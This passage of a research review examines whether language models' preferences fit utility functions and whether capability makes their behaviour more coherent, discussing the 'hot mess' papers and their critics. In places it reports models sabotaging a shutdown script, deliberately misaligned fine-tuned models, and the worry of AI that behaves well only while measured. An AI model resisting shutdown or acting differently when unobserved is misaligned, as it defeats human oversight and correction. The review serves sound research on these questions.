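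In the researchers' own experiments, models had to begin whatever task they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work of similar length, such as writing crossword clues. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. According to the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite question types was typically large enough to predict its choice between them 97% of the time.

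A preference that shows up when a model chooses between tasks may still not affect how well the model does a task. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. In one version the outcome ranked high in the model's fitted utilities, and in the other it ranked low. Language-model judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with which piece.

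The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced work that the judges preferred 77% of the time. They did take into account what the sponsor would fund, since the quality of their work fell when the prize was something harmful.

An agent that maximised expected utility over these outcomes would write better when better writing made its preferred outcome more likely. The models didn't, even though the same utilities predicted 94% of their held-out choices. They may not have believed the sponsor would pay. Or the utilities may describe how models answer questions about outcomes and have little to do with what guides their work.

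Other evidence suggests that models' preferences do predict some of their behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences seem to predict behaviour best when the action is itself a choice between options.

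### Where one function predicts new choices

Shopping is a useful test because companies want models to buy things for people. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The answers differed widely from those of even the best-fitting utility function. However, the models were judging someone else's preferences, and numerical answers can reveal inconsistencies that a ranking would not.

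Context also affects models' shopping choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, which is sensible because a treat serves a different purpose from a routine purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had a smaller effect, but one that is harder to justify.

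Models' concern for others also depends on how researchers measure it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference questions than in strategic games. Predictions of game play based on the questions would have overestimated the models' generosity.

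| Domain | What one function predicts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Described outcomes | Most held-out forced choices | How well a model works towards outcomes it ranks highly |
| Known risks and returns | Most choices between two options | Strength of preference when a third option appears, and choices after emotional prompts |
| Choice of task | Which kind of question a model will answer | Some models with strong position habits |
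| Moral trade-offs | Some choices within one set, especially for GPT-5.2 | The same choices in the opposite order |
| Purchases for a user | Little so far | Numerical values, and choices when the context changes |
| Strategic games | Little, if measured by separate questions | Concern for partners and the environment |

The leading laboratories have since released stronger models than any in these studies. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos includes some task preferences, but it covers only five features of tasks, such as difficulty and urgency. Current models usually reason before they answer, so the single-letter tests may underestimate their consistency. They also spend much of their time on long tasks with many choices that nobody has listed in advance, and forced choices between two options provide little evidence about those.

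## Does behaviour become more coherent as capability rises?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models fit a utility function better than smaller ones, and coherence arguments give a reason to expect pressure in the same direction. Two other results seem to conflict with this. In a survey, people judged smarter animals, organisations and AI systems to be less coherent than simpler ones. In experiments on language models, mistakes on the hardest questions sometimes became less consistent as the models grew. Most of the apparent conflict arises because each study defined coherence differently.

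### Sixty entities, ranked twice

The most direct attempt to compare organisms, people, organisations and machines is a small survey in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He suspected that as agents become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes more inconsistent and self-defeating, or more of a "hot mess".

Four volunteers each wrote a list, and together the lists named 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of the participants his hypothesis. He asked the people sorting by coherence how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour. He also phrased this as how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent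 set of goals, and as how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

One group of raters ranked living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. Raters also judged the machine-learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

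Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters all knew him, and all had or were working towards a PhD. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. The three phrasings can lead to different ratings of the same person. A woman who runs a bakery, raises two children and sings in a choir may do each well without ever working against herself, but it's hard to name one fixed goal that explains what she does.

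Cleverer behaviour may also just be harder to understand. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. Conversely, a rater asked only how well a goal describes each system would rank a thermostat near the top, even though a simple rule describes it just as well.

The list of organisations has another problem, because the volunteer had to think of them. An organisation might become well known for being clever or for being single-minded, and those that are neither rarely come to mind. Among those that do, the two traits would tend to be negatively correlated even if they were unrelated across organisations in general.

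### Is a hot mess less dangerous?

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman consistency, and that failures resembling industrial accidents are more likely. In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) considers a comment by the writer Gwern a sufficient refutation.

Gwern's comment applies the same reasoning to amoebas. People are much less coherent than amoebas, so by that reasoning amoebas would have little to fear from people. Yet people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence in the survey, and it still passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey. The survey would be reassuring only if we knew that incoherence grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in power, which a ranking can't show.

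Sohl-Dickstein had noticed the same gap. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9. If another agent has a capability of 100 and applies only half of it coherently, its effective capability is 50, so it gets far more done despite being less coherent.

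Other critics would ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. People change their minds and break their resolutions, yet they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly ever appear by accident. A system with that much influence could be dangerous to anyone who can't choose its aims, even if those aims are inconsistent. This seems right to me about danger, but it doesn't settle whether a utility function would help us predict what the system does, because a system can be powerful and still hard to model, as Congress is.

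The survey's instructions also told raters to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence, but AI developers care mostly about that effectiveness. Their customers want agents that finish the job, and an agent that keeps undoing its own work won't finish it.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

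error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10, and three models each try it four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
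| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11, 11, 15, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first makes the same mistake every time, while the second's mistakes vary. The researchers wanted to know which kind of failure to expect from advanced AI. Errors should be mostly bias if a model reliably pursues the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it fails erratically.

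The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On SWE-bench, models tried to fix real software problems, and the researchers recorded which automated tests each fix passed. They also asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on log-probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

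The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a model with a larger budget may be better at going back and correcting itself, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

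Error-incoherence did not consistently fall with model size. As the Qwen3 models grew, it fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 didn't. Accuracy improved with size throughout.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as we'd expect from statistics, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to 0.23. But an agent can't average over several attempts when its action is irreversible, such as deleting a database.

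### A network that imitates an optimiser

In the remaining experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by moving downhill in steps. Each network received its current position as a string of digits and output the next step. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and in the test each took 2,048 steps using its own predictions.

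Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In this experiment, unlike the others, the networks always chose their most likely next digit, so two runs from the same position would have been identical. The variance came from starting in 4,096 different positions, so it measures how much the end point depends on the start, not whether a network does the same thing twice.

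RobertM objects that the small networks lost the path and got stuck, rather than aiming at the wrong place. A bias caused by lack of ability is no evidence about what a system would do if it could reach its goal.

### What the critics say about the measure

RobertM's main complaint is that error-incoherence can be high even when there is hardly any error, because it is the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, but it isn't a hot mess in the ordinary sense because it almost never goes wrong. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent, and RobertM says that a rock is too.

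One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on the post. He accepted the point about the broken model, but said the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies what the rock is supposed to achieve. He thought the nearly perfect model would be good news, because if it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would probably vary from one run to the next.

I don't think that reply follows from the measurements, because getting a chemistry question wrong isn't pursuing a goal. A model can misdate the same battle every time without having any goal, and one whose goal was to take control of a laboratory could still date every battle correctly. The author also replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. That holds if the test includes the situations where the AI acts on its aims, but RobertM's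 worry is about systems that behave well for as long as someone is measuring them.

Some variation is also good strategy. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best players of many games randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who notices, so we expect an excellent player to vary its moves. A measure that treats all variation as noise would misclassify this deliberate variation.

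The result on reasoning length has held up better, and RobertM doesn't dispute it. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments can be found for several. Answers reached through long reasoning would then vary more, whoever was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also accepts the finding, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

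One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Hägele and colleagues changed the paper's term from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and rewrote the accompanying blog post. They now describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still hold that a future model's failures may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of goals it wasn't trained to pursue, but they warn that a model could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that it was trained to pursue.

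### How accuracy can raise error-incoherence

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more specific problem with the version of the formula used for single-letter answers. Its "average" answer is almost exactly the model's most common one, so if that answer is right, bias is close to zero and all of the remaining error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

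Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. This ratio can rise as a model gets better and steadier. Here is a made-up case with ten questions and ten attempts at each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 5 | 1 |
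| Other questions | 5, right 6 times in 10 | 9, right 9 times in 10 |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 70 | 19 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 20 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 20/70 = 0.29 | 9/19 = 0.47 |

The larger model changes its answer less than half as often as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is higher because it avoids most of the smaller model's consistent mistakes.

Using squared errors instead of logarithms doesn't remove the problem. With two possible answers, a model that is wrong a fraction e of the time has an error of 2e and a variance of 2e(1 − e). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − e, which is its accuracy on that question.

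Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, both on these questions and on GPQA. So larger models answered these questions more consistently, even where error-incoherence rose.

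Error-incoherence is still a sensible measure of whether a model that has just failed would fail in the same way again. In the example, about half of the larger model's wrong answers are lapses that another attempt would probably fix. But a rising share of such lapses among the errors doesn't show that the model's behaviour as a whole is becoming less consistent.

The finding on reasoning length is harder to explain this way. Models are less accurate on the questions that take them longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence.

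### Do newer models contradict themselves?

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in the summer of 2025. Graham and colleagues tested 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and tried to separate real inconsistency from two other reasons why a model might give different answers.

The question put to a model may be ambiguous, or the model may be indifferent between the options. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Two other researchers later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. As an example of indifference, Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to state preferences and chose a neutral option every time once the researchers added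 one.

They therefore wrote 175 short questions where neither excuse seemed likely, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to each model 20 times, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the spread is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and e^H is the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two scores 2. If it departs from its usual position once in 20 attempts, it scores about 1.2.

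The chat models averaged 1.06. They took the same position in all 20 attempts on between 71% and 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so these scores don't prove the models are consistent in general. They also leave little room to see whether the more capable chat models do better.

The larger differences came from training. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on narrow sets of examples, following methods that other groups had used to produce deliberately misaligned models. After training on insecure computer code, the model took an average of about 2.4 positions on each question. When they asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original model gave the same one every time.

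This version's school mathematics score also fell from 94% to 78%, so lost ability may explain some of the contradictions. But another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography, kept its mathematics score and still contradicted itself much more than the original model. It was about as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. For two other versions, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored the original model's consistency.

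All these versions are the same size and started from the same network. A model's consistency can therefore change a great deal without any increase in capability, which is a reason for caution about forecasts based on capability alone.

### Why the trends don't contradict each other

Utility functions fit larger models better, yet a larger share of those models' errors sometimes comes from variance. These findings are compatible because being consistent on repeated trials and having preferences that fit a utility function are different properties, and an agent can have either without the other.

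Someone with cyclic preferences among three options may give the same answers every time. Her choices then have no variance, but no utility function over the options fits them. The language model that picked a kayak over another outcome 84% of the time was inconsistent, but a random-utility model predicts this kind of variation and may fit its choices perfectly.

Error-incoherence also applies only where there is a right answer, and it leaves out the model's correct answers. A model could have a perfectly stable ranking of 500 outcomes and still make scattered mistakes in organic chemistry. As it improved, its few remaining mistakes might come almost entirely from variance, while its ranking stayed the same.

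Probability judgements are another example. If there is a 50% chance of rain, and a train is late 60% of the time in rain and 20% of the time otherwise, the overall chance that it is late must be 40%. *Latent Coherence (2026)* tested whether seven frontier models' estimates were consistent in this way. DeepSeek's model had the second-lowest random noise but the largest share of persistent error, meaning that its estimates were repeatedly inconsistent with one another in the same way. Someone who checked only whether it gave similar estimates each time would have thought it one of the better models. Within every model, less coherent estimates also tended to be less accurate.

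| Measure | What researchers compare | As capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Judged coherence (Sohl-Dickstein) | People's opinions of how well one utility function explains an entity | Falls within each category |
| Fit of a utility function (Mazeika and colleagues) | Forced choices between described outcomes | Improves |
| Error-incoherence (Hägele and colleagues) | Variance as a share of error | Falls on easy questions, stays level or rises on the hardest |
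| Disagreement between attempts (Graham and colleagues) | Repeated answers to the same exam questions | Falls |
| Agent reliability (Rabanser and colleagues) | Repeated runs, altered conditions and stated confidence | Improves slowly |

Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, who altered the options in a controlled way. A model that picks A over B should still pick A when A has more of whatever made it attractive, but models at every level of capability often didn't. Despite their improved fit, the fitted utilities may therefore describe choices among the original 500 outcomes better than choices among slightly different ones.

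The last row of the table comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 models released over two years. Reliability improved much less than accuracy did. One part of their score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If it succeeds a fraction p of the time, its consistency is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. Consistency is 0.64 at a success rate of 10%, 0 at 50%, and 0.64 again at 90%. So as an agent learns a task it could never do before, its results first become less consistent and then more so.

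Whether behaviour appears to become more consistent as agents improve can depend on whether we follow one task or keep moving to harder ones. On a fixed task, enough improvement makes results consistent. But people give more capable agents harder work, and there will usually be some tasks at which the newest agent succeeds about half the time. Someone who watches only those tasks will keep seeing erratic behaviour, even if the agent has become completely dependable at everything its predecessor found difficult.
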